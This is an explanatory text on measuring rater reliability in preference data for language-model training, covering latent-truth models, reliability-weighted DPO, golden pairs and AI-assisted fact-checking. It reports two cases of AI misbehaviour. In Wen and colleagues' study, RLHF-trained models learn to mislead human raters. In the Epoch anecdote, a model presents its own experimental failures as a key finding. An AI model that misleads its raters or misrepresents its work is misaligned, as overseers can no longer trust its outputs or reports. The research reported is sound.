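For a dataset with a low agreement figure, the following order puts the inexpensive checks first:

1. Take a random sample of at least 300 pairs with four or more independent votes each. Calculate A and S, check that S lies within its limits, and work out the cap on indistinguishable pairs.
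2. Check whether individual raters lean consistently toward long, formatted or cautious answers on the undecided pairs. Make the same count on pairs with a clear winner, so that there is something to compare it with.
3. Show raters some undecided pairs again on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who did this after three days chose the same side in 74% of the cases they had first called "much better" but only 59% of those they had called "slightly better."
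4. For 50 to 100 of the undecided pairs, ask raters for written reasons. Then show them the opposite verdict and its reasons, and ask whether they made a mistake, still disagree or find both answers equally good.
5. Have someone with enough time and the right tools check the facts in the same pairs, including those on which the raters now agree.

Suppose step 4 covers 100 randomly chosen undecided pairs, and raters find the answers equally good on 40 of them. The 95% interval for the share of ties among all undecided pairs is roughly 30% to 50%. This is precise enough to decide whether to address ties or mistakes first, but it does not identify the other tied pairs in the dataset.

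## Estimating the better answer and each rater's reliability together

Three raters judge the same large set of preference pairs, and nobody knows which answers are better. The first rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of the pairs, and those two agree with each other on 52%. Under two assumptions, these figures imply that the first rater picks the better answer 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, even though all three agreement rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

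The first assumption is that every pair has a better answer, which rater j picks with probability p_j, the rater's reliability. If the team numbers the answers at random, the better one is equally often answer 1 and answer 2. The second assumption is that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let c₁₂ stand for 2A₁₂ − 1, which is also kappa for a forced choice. The equation becomes c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and combining the three agreement figures cancels the other two raters:

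(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

In the example this is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9. The same calculation gives a p of 0.6 for each of the other raters. Two weak raters agree with each other barely more often than chance, but each agrees somewhat more often with a strong one.

Suppose the first rater now picks answer A and the other two pick B. If A is better, these votes occur with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, they occur with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So A is better with probability 0.144 / 0.18 = 0.8, even though it lost the vote. Always following the first rater picks the better answer on 90% of the pairs, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

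Two raters are too few to estimate each one's reliability, because they provide only one agreement rate. An agreement rate of 58% fits reliabilities of 90% and 60%, 70% and 70%, or 100% and 58%. When the two raters disagree, their votes are not enough to tell which one is right.

Three raters are barely enough, because a small sampling error can change the estimates a lot. With 1,000 pairs, the 52% has a margin of error of about three points. At 53%, the formula would have given 83% for the first rater, and at 51% it would have given an impossible value above 100%. More raters help because each new one adds an agreement figure with every other rater. With four raters, the team can also test the assumptions by checking whether c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ are equal apart from sampling error, as the assumptions imply.

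The formula gives only the square of 2p₁ − 1, so reliabilities of 10%, 40% and 40% fit the votes as well as 90%, 60% and 60% do. To rule out the lower set, the team has to assume that its raters are mostly better than chance.

### The full algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) solved the general problem for medical records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable. Its latent-truth model works with any number of raters, missing votes and more than two labels.

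The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each possible vote. The entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that rater j votes l when the true label is k. The matrix captures habits that a single reliability figure would miss. Suppose one rater votes "tie" on 80% of true ties but also on 60% of the pairs with a better answer, while another votes "tie" on 70% of true ties and 5% of the other pairs. A tie vote from the first rater multiplies the odds of a true tie by only 1.3, while one from the second multiplies them by 14.

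The difficulty is that the team needs the true labels to estimate the matrices and the matrices to estimate the true labels. The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote. Let T_i(k) be the current probability that k is the true label of pair i.
2. Update the raters. θ_j(k, l) is the sum of T_i(k) over the pairs on which rater j voted l, divided by the sum of T_i(k) over all the pairs that rater j judged. The overall share of each label, π_k, is the average of T_i(k).
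3. Update the labels. T_i(k) is proportional to π_k Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij), where y_ij is rater j's vote on pair i. Rescale so that the probabilities for each pair add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure," and the opening example shows the slowness. Starting from a majority vote, the first round estimates the raters' reliabilities at 82%, 76% and 76%, and the second at 78%, 70% and 70%. The first rater's figure then climbs back to about 86% after 100 rounds and takes several hundred to come within a point of 90%. A rule that stops when no reliability changes by more than 0.1 points in a round would stop with the first rater at about 83%. This example is extreme, with only three raters, two of them weak. But the documentation for software from Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, includes a maximum number of rounds, so a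 team should check whether its estimates settled or the run reached the limit.

The starting point matters because EM can settle on estimates that no small change would improve, even though better ones exist. A team can run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, instead split the raters into three groups and estimate each group's average confusion matrix from how the groups' votes vary together, much as the opening formula does for three individuals. They then derive each rater's matrix and use these matrices as EM's starting point. They prove that, under certain conditions, even one round of EM from there comes close to the best accuracy any method could guarantee. One condition is that, on average, each group gives the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

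Raters with few votes cause a different problem. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a rater has judged only four pairs on which A is better and voted for A each time. EM then estimates a 100% chance that this rater votes for A when A is better, so a single vote for B from this rater could outweigh everyone else's votes. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this by starting each rater with eight imaginary votes per true label, 60% of them correct. The same rater's estimate is then (4 + 4.8) / 12, or about 73%. Another option is partial pooling, which pulls each rater's estimate toward the group's average, most strongly for raters with few votes.

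### Pairs that are hard for everyone

Dawid and Skene assume that a rater is equally reliable on all pairs with the same true label. The all-or-nothing dataset from the previous section violates this assumption because 74% of its pairs are coin tosses. The opening formula converts its raw agreement of 63% into a reliability of 75.5% for each rater, as if this were the dataset of mild favorites. After three unanimous votes, the model would assign a 97% probability that the chosen answer is better, but 42% of the pairs with such votes are coin tosses.

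In *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Burrell and Schoenebeck checked the assumption on seven crowdsourced datasets with two labels and known answers. They split each dataset by correct label and found clear differences in difficulty within 10 of the 14 groups. The typical gap between a worker's accuracy on one label and on the other ranged from 7 points for movie reviews to 41 points for pictures of birds. This gap matters less for forced choices, where random numbering makes "answer 1" and "answer 2" interchangeable unless a rater favors one side of the screen.

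GLAD, a model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed for labeling images, adds a difficulty for each item:

P(rater j is right on item i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_j β_i))

Here α_j is rater j's skill and β_i, which is always positive, is how easy item i is. A rater with a skill of 2.2 is right 90% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when it is 0.1. As β approaches zero, every rater's chance of being right approaches one half. An indistinguishable pair therefore does not count against the raters who judged it, provided the model estimates that its β is near zero.

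In a simulation with 50 raters and equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues report 25 good raters for every bad one, but a majority vote would almost never have failed with that ratio, because the good raters were right on at least 95% of the images. The published error rates fit the reverse ratio, 25 bad raters for every good one, which is much more favorable to a model designed to identify experts.

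The test with real votes is more informative. Twenty crowd workers cast 3,572 votes on whether the smiles in 160 photos showed enjoyment or were only social. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78% of the photos and majority vote matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photos. Each photo had about 22 votes. A preference pair with four votes leaves little information for estimating its difficulty.

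GLAD also cannot represent a pair that misleads people. Anyone with positive skill is right at least half the time on every item, but nine raters in ten might choose the clearly explained calculation that ends at 1,500. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, describe each item by its difficulty, its discriminativeness (how sharply success rises with skill) and its guessability. Models of exam questions combine the same three properties, in a formula that Burrell and Schoenebeck give as:

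P(right) = g + (1 − g) σ( a(θ − b) )

θ is the rater's skill, b the difficulty, a the discriminativeness and g the chance of success by guessing. If g is 0.5, weak raters guess on hard pairs. If g is 0, raters whose skill is below the difficulty are right less than half the time, which describes a misleading pair. The model can recognize such a pair only if it has already identified the strong raters from other pairs.

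### Careless raters, comparisons and text

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is designed to identify raters who aren't trying. It models rater j as either giving the correct label or, with probability s_j, spamming, which means voting by habit regardless of the item, such as by clicking left or alternating. If a rater chooses each of two answers half the time when spamming, their reliability is 1 − s_j/2, so a reliability of 60% implies spam on 80% of the pairs.

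This works well for finding someone who always clicks left, as long as the team codes the votes by position on the screen. However, MACE counts honest mistakes as spam. Even if the raters in the dataset of mild favorites all read every pair, MACE would estimate that they spam 49% of the time.

Crowd-BT adapts the Bradley-Terry rule to raters of different quality. Each answer has a score, and each rater has a probability q_j of reporting the preference that the scores imply. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, compare its formula with a close relative:

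Crowd-BT: P(A beats B) = q_j σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q_j) σ(r_B − r_A)

Scaled: P(A beats B) = σ( α_j (r_A − r_B) )

The two formulas differ most on obvious pairs. With a score gap of 6, a rater with q = 0.8 still picks the worse answer one time in five, while a rater with α = 0.5 does so one time in twenty. The first formula suits raters who sometimes click without reading, and the second suits raters who read but find close pairs hard. A rater's error rate on golden pairs with an obvious difference would show which formula fits that rater better.

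Crowd-BT estimates scores for a fixed list of items, but most preference datasets compare each answer only once. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* therefore uses the scaled formula with one neural network that scores every item. Its tasks involve training a program to control simulated robots. Because the network generalizes across similar items, the method can estimate reliability even if no two raters judged the same pair. A negative α_j marks a rater who consistently picks the worse option, and the model reverses that rater's votes. Changing the sign of every score and every α leaves the fit the same, so the method also needs a reliable majority to choose the right direction. With a reliable majority, it chose correctly in about 99% of synthetic tests.

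Other models learn to predict the label from the item's content while they estimate the raters' reliability. In step 3 of the algorithm, a classifier's prediction for each item replaces the overall share π_k, and the classifier then retrains on the updated labels. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (Liao, Kar and Fidler, 2021) built on this idea to label about 125,000 images in simulations based on real workers' errors. Its method reached 80% accuracy with 0.35 votes per image, while the version without a classifier needed 6.7 times as many.

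For preference pairs, the classifier would be a reward model. That makes single votes more useful but can reinforce bias. If the reward model comes to favor long answers, raters who favor them will look reliable, their votes will count for more, and the reward model will learn the same bias again. Liao and colleagues found a similar feedback loop when their classifier learned from unlabeled images, and had to counteract it.

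### Estimated reliability in preference-based training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's model in training language models. They applied it only to helpfulness judgments, covering 10,461 MultiPref pairs with votes from 227 raters and 11,824 HelpSteer2 pairs. The possible true labels were "A better," "tie" and "B better."

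Each rater's score is the average of the diagonal of their confusion matrix. This gives the three labels equal weight, so the score is not the share of pairs the rater got right. A rater who guesses scores 0.33, and one who always finds the better answer but never calls a tie scores 0.67. On MultiPref, the mean score was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had judged very few pairs.

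The estimated share of ties rose from 12% under an unweighted vote to 29% on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues interpret the additional ties as ambiguous pairs that a plain vote forces into a decision. That is plausible, but "tie" here is a statistical class. If raters rarely press the tie button, the model may learn that votes on "ties" usually split between A and B. It would then put pairs on which raters' tastes differ in the same class as pairs whose answers are equally good.

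The model sometimes picked a winner when the raters split evenly. For example, two raters preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred the other, and the model chose A. This may be because the raters differed in reliability, but it may also be because of how the answers were labeled. On MultiPref, A won 60% of pairs by unweighted vote and B won 28%, so π_k favors A before the model uses any votes on the pair. Assigning the labels A and B at random would remove this advantage.

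After removing the ties, Huang and colleagues weight each remaining pair by how strongly its raters agree. They ignore tie votes at this stage and let P be the share of the total reliability score behind answer A. The weight comes from the entropy H, a measure of how evenly the support is divided:

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

s = 1 − H

weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The constant λ controls how much the weights differ and is normally 1. The pair's DPO loss is then multiplied by the weight. If all the raters have the same reliability score, the weights are:

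| Votes for each answer | Agreement s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

A pair with maximum disagreement keeps a weight of 0.50, more than half that of a unanimous pair. Differences in reliability barely change this weight, which rises only to 0.52 if two raters with scores of 0.8 oppose two with scores of 0.5. The weight also ignores tie votes, so two votes for A and two ties get the same weight as four votes for A, unless the model has already classed the pair as a tie.

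Huang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often language model judges preferred the trained models' answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. It covers AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts. Each cell gives the percentage with ordinary votes first, then with estimated labels and weights.

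| Training data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference-based training in the study | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
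| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

The method improved 22 of the 24 results. With DPO and IPO, the changes ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of three. The largest gains came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had made the models much worse. Even with the new method, those models did worse on Arena-Hard than before training. All these scores reflect the preferences of model judges, so they don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

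In an ablation, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time to see where the gains came from. The figures are for Llama with DPO on MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Weights without estimated labels | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Estimated labels without weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| Ordinary DPO without low-confidence votes | 36.1 | 45.2 |

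The estimated labels account for most of the gain, and the weights alone added almost nothing. Using s directly as the weight, which gives evenly split pairs no influence, did no better than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (35.5). The best result on that test, 39.1, came with λ = 3, which keeps all the weights between 0.50 and 0.66. As λ increased from 0.5 to 3, the score went from 36.1 to 38.3, then 36.4, then 39.1. Because the score varies this much, a one-point difference in the ablation may be chance.

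The estimated labels both change some winners and remove more pairs as ties (3,037, compared with 1,284 under the unweighted vote). Huang and colleagues do not compare this with simply dropping the same number of closely split pairs, so the gain may have little to do with knowing which raters are reliable. They also report that training takes about 19% less time, which matches the 19% reduction in the number of pairs.

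Their comparison with confidence filtering does not settle the question, because the filter removed only the 1,712 of 41,844 votes (4%) that raters had marked "not confident" or "random guess." Raters said they were guessing on just 0.7% of votes, although almost half of MultiPref's pairs have votes for both sides. Unless most of these splits come from firm but opposed preferences, either raters rarely notice that they are guessing or they rarely say so.

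HelpSteer2 gives another reason for doubt because its public data does not identify the raters. Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the list in place of identity, so "rater 1" is whoever came first on each pair. They argue that the positions carry useful information because the six score patterns differ and training improved. But a model that treats all raters as identical can still learn a tie class and remove split pairs, which might have produced the same improvement. Running the method on MultiPref with shuffled rater codes would show how much the identities contribute.

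### When the model trusts the wrong people

A latent-truth model estimates reliability from agreement, so raters who make the same errors can appear more reliable than they are. Suppose the first rater in the opening example is still right 90% of the time, but the other two always pick the longer answer, which is better on 60% of the pairs. Each of them still agrees with the first rater on 58% of the pairs, but they now always agree with each other. The formula gives these two raters a reliability of 100% and the first rater 58%. The result would be the same if they had both copied from a chatbot that was right 60% of the time.

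The check with four raters would show that something is wrong. If the fourth rater is careful, independent and right 90% of the time, c₁₄c₂₃ is 0.64 while the other two products are 0.03. But the check cannot show which pair shares a mistake, raters 2 and 3 or raters 1 and 4. More votes from people with the same habit would only increase the model's confidence. Detecting shared error requires answers of known quality, and the next section covers cases where it has been measured.

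The model can also assign competent raters a low reliability because their taste is in the minority. Suppose seven raters prefer detailed answers and three prefer short ones, and each follows that preference 90% of the time. The model treats the majority's preference as correct and estimates the three raters' reliability at 10%. It then counts their votes for a short answer as evidence for the detailed one, so a vote of seven to three is treated like ten to nothing. Reversing votes helps when a rater has misread the instructions and keeps picking the worse answer, but here it counts real disagreement as agreement.

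In a more realistic case, taste might decide only a third of the pairs while everyone is right 90% of the time on the others. The three would then get a reliability of 63% and look like mediocre raters. Liu and colleagues note that preference data typically has no true label because raters may legitimately differ. Huang and colleagues accept this too, and say their estimated preference combines conflicting votes without necessarily identifying one objectively correct answer. But the calculation still gives less influence to people who disagree with the majority, so a team should check a rater's repeats and golden pairs before reducing that rater's influence.

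Estimates for individual raters are also imprecise. Even if the true labels were known, 20 votes from a rater with a reliability of 70% would give a 95% range of about 50% to 90%. Narrowing that range to 65% to 75% takes about 320 votes, and more when the model also has to infer the labels. Simulations can hide all these problems. Liao and colleagues found that simulated workers with evenly spread mistakes made labeling look too easy, because real people tend to confuse the same things.

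### When a majority vote is enough

If all raters are equally reliable and independent, no weighting can beat a majority vote on a forced choice. Weighting also gains little when reliabilities differ moderately. For example, if five independent raters have reliabilities of 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 65%, a majority vote is right on 90.0% of the pairs. The best possible weighting, which requires knowing every reliability exactly, is right on 90.8%. The two methods differ only when the two best raters oppose the other three. Estimated weights would gain less and could even be less accurate than a majority vote.

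Research on crowdsourced data supports this. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite earlier work showing that public datasets commonly have at least five votes per item, and that with that many votes, many advanced methods do no better than a majority vote. In their own seven datasets, most workers were reasonably reliable, and exceptional experts did not seem to matter much. Liao and colleagues also note that no method of this kind consistently beats the others.

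A latent-truth model is most useful when each pair has only a few votes, raters differ greatly in reliability and each rater has judged hundreds of pairs. A crowd with many careless workers or a mixed group of experts and novices may meet these conditions. The model also requires a question with a correct answer, such as which calculation is right.

A team can run both methods and have an expert examine the pairs on which they disagree, since these are the only verdicts the model changes. It can also fix the labels of its golden pairs before the algorithm starts. Whitehill and colleagues describe doing this in GLAD by giving each known label a very high initial probability. With enough known answers, the model is less likely to estimate that the wrong group of raters is reliable, provided that the golden pairs include pairs that elicit the mistakes raters share.

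## Testing raters on answers whose quality is known

If nine raters in ten choose the clearly explained calculation that ends at 1,500, two raters drawn from the group agree 82% of the time. That gives a kappa of 0.64, which counts as "substantial." Agreement would be just as high if nine in ten had chosen the correct answer, so it cannot show that raters are right. To test that, a team has to give raters pairs of answers where it knows from another source which answer is better.

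Golden questions test raters on easy pairs of answers whose quality is already known, to catch people who aren't trying. Measuring what attentive raters miss requires harder pairs, and more of them.

### Where the known answers come from

The easiest method is to plant an error. Someone takes a correct answer, makes one change, such as altering two digits in the last row of a table, and pairs the altered copy with the original. The team then knows which answer is better and why. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A planted error may contradict the lines around it, while a model that makes a mistake early often carries it consistently through the rest of the answer.

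For problems with checkable results, such as math questions and programming tasks, the team can test raters on errors that models actually made by collecting real answers and pairing a right one with a wrong one. This works only if the answer key is correct, and keys can be surprisingly bad. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and traced 148 to a faulty benchmark or grader and only four to the model.

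*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for people. Four raters answered each of 315 candidate questions, and about one response in five was marked wrong. A reviewer attributed 244 of these 248 responses to rater error and the other four to a problem with the question or its key. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that a key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model's answer contradicts it than when a single rater's does.

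In the same project, people tended to do worse on the types of question where models did better (rank correlation −0.64 across 19 types). The candidates were all written to make models fail, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Still, a team that selects test pairs because models get them wrong could easily miss the kinds of pair that its raters get wrong.

Many questions in law, medicine or design have no checkable result, so the team has to rely on expert verdicts. The experts should have the sources and as much time as they need, and should judge independently. Even then, the test measures agreement with experts, so any mistake the experts share ends up in the answer key.

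### Sensitivity and readiness to approve

Signal detection theory provides a measure of how well raters tell good answers from bad ones. It assumes that a rater perceives the quality of each answer with some random error. The rater's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the average difference between their impressions of the better and worse answers, divided by the standard deviation of that error.

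In a choice between two answers, the rater picks the one that seems better. The difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because both impressions contain error. Therefore:

share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(share correct)

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If raters are right 55% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.126 and d′ is about 0.18. If they are right 75.5% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.755) is 0.690 and d′ is about 0.98. Raters who guess have a d′ of 0, and raters with a d′ of 2 are right 92% of the time.

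Verdicts on single answers also depend on how readily a rater approves. Let H be the share of good answers that the rater approves and F the share of bad answers that the rater approves. Then:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

readiness to approve = ½ (Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F))

A readiness of 0 means the rater approves good answers as often as they reject bad ones. A positive value means they lean toward approval. The three raters below all have a d′ of 1.

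| Rater | Readiness to approve | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Accuracy if half the answers are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −0.5 | 50% | 16% | 67% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Lenient | 0.5 | 84% | 50% | 67% |

The lenient rater approves three times as many bad answers as the strict one but is no worse at telling good from bad. If a team sees false approvals rise, it also has to check how often its raters approve good answers before it concludes that they have become worse at telling the two apart.

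*EduPanel* (2026) provides both rates. Experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments. H is therefore 90% and F is 56%, which gives a d′ of 1.28 − 0.15 = 1.13 and a readiness of 0.72. The experts were moderately able to recognize errors but accepted more than half of them, partly because they were reluctant to object. They caught 40% of the errors where the AI had missed something and 51% of those where it had reported something wrongly.

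If half the assessments had been wrong, these experts would have judged 67% of them correctly. With no bias toward either verdict, the same sensitivity would have given 71%. In a side-by-side choice between a correct assessment and a faulty one, the theory predicts that they would choose correctly 79% of the time, because the rater can compare two impressions and needs no threshold. Real experts might not do that well if the theory's assumptions fail, but the calculation is another reason to use comparisons.

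### Two early experiments

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes, about half of them written by people. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3, so their sensitivity with GPT-3 was about zero. In the GPT-3 groups, they answered "human" about two thirds of the time. Workers still chose "definitely" rather than "possibly" in about half of their answers.

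Another 1,170 workers first received one of three kinds of brief training. Three practice texts, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation, worked best, raising accuracy to about 55%. The improvement was significant overall but not for stories, news or recipes separately. Workers may have struggled partly because they focused on form, such as spelling and tone. In a sample of the untrained workers' explanations, comments on form were nearly twice as common as comments on content.

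Readers who can't tell who wrote a text may still be able to judge its quality. They may not know whether a person or GPT-3 wrote a recipe, but still notice that it lists eggs and never uses them. Texts may also contain clues to their authorship even when people do no better than chance at identifying it. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), current models rarely mistake a fully human document for AI writing, and their accuracy at detecting who supplied the prose and the ideas rises closely with their general capability.

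In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested raters' judgments of output quality. In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference-based training, without knowing which was which.

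| Task and source of the training signal | Raters' accuracy, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The other published figures make it unlikely that raters merely became more lenient, although the last column alone could mean that. Approving an answer adds an error if the answer is wrong and removes one if it is correct. In the programming task, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and errors by 14.4, while the share of correct programs barely changed, so nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the first reading task, approvals rose by only 6.0 points but errors by 15.6, so raters must have approved fewer correct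 answers than before.

Carelessness does not explain the decline either. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before (558 seconds, up from 540). But three minutes was too short to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. Raters had to rely heavily on the argument they were supposed to be judging, which probably explains why they did poorly on this task even before the training.

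The figures from both experiments are out of date, because the models were far weaker than today's. The experiments' methods are still useful, particularly counting false approvals separately.

### Errors that survive a majority vote

More recently, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Carefully chosen raters had established whether each sentence was accurate. Then 475 crowd workers judged the sentences with the help of online research. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings.

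Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right on 80.6% of the sentences. If every sentence had been equally hard and the raters had erred independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Voting removed roughly a fifth of the errors instead of three fifths. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as incorrect and recorded tied votes as "inaccurate."

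The rest may have come from guessing on some sentences, where the majority would be right only half the time, and from shared errors on others, perhaps because the raters all found the same unreliable website. More votes would not help in either case.

A team can separate these causes if it knows the correct answers and has about ten votes on each item. When raters guess, the votes cluster around five to five, and nine or more of the ten are wrong only 1.1% of the time. If 20 of 200 test pairs have nine or ten wrong votes, guessing would account for about two of them. The others are errors the raters share or mistakes in the answer key. A team that measured only agreement, without an answer key, would have counted these pairs among the best in the dataset.

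A second measure works with fewer votes per pair. The team takes every wrong vote and checks how often another rater was wrong on the same pair. If a quarter of all votes are wrong and errors are independent, this rate is also a quarter. A much higher rate means the mistakes are concentrated on certain pairs, but it does not show whether the raters were guessing or misled.

### Practice, expertise and rubrics

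Practice seems to help considerably. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers for a third round of experiments, unaided individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. They did not assign practice at random, so accuracy may have risen because weaker raters left, but the improvement is larger than the one Clark and colleagues got from three practice texts.

Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate ratings. The *EduPanel* experts missed more than half of the planted errors, and Wen and colleagues' programmers misjudged 31% of the programs even before the model's training, although they could run the code. None of these experiments compared experts with novices on the same items, or compared the same raters when given three minutes and thirty minutes. A team can make both comparisons at little cost, for example by giving a random half of its raters more time on the test pairs.

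Raters can also judge an answer in parts. Jain and colleagues had raters check single sentences instead of whole answers because reliable labels were easier to collect that way. For work that nobody can check by searching the web, a rubric similarly splits the judgment by listing what a good answer must contain.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI graded models on its own routine work, using rubrics based on what it expects of employees. The best models met 65% of the rubric items on average. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A rater who only asks which of two reports is better could easily miss this, but a rubric item about the experiment's settings would direct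 the rater to it. The total score can still mislead. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs from an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later test met the employee standard.

*EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, uses an overall rubric score and a checklist. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating six models on 413 questions. The paper also reports an AI judge's scores for four of the models.

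| Model | Experts' rubric score | AI judge's rubric score | Checklist items met, experts | Checklist items met, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |

*EuroExec* concludes that no automatic measure matches human evaluation on such tasks. The table supports this less firmly, because experts and the AI judge ranked these four models in the same order on both measures. The judge differed mainly by exaggerating the gaps between rubric scores and giving most models lower checklist scores. The comparison measures agreement between people and an AI, and there is no answer key to show which of them was right. Neither *EuroExec* nor the Epoch project tested whether raters catch more known errors with a rubric than without one.

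### AI help that works and AI help that misleads

An AI model can search for evidence, write a critique or give its own verdict before the rater decides. This help is useful only if assisted raters do better than both unaided raters and the AI's verdict alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone.

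Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and looked for sentences that people still judged more accurately. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 it was least confident about. The majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3% of those 280. Using the human majority vote for them and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tested nine forms of help, each with a separate group of about 70 raters. On the 280 hard sentences, unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help made a significant difference.

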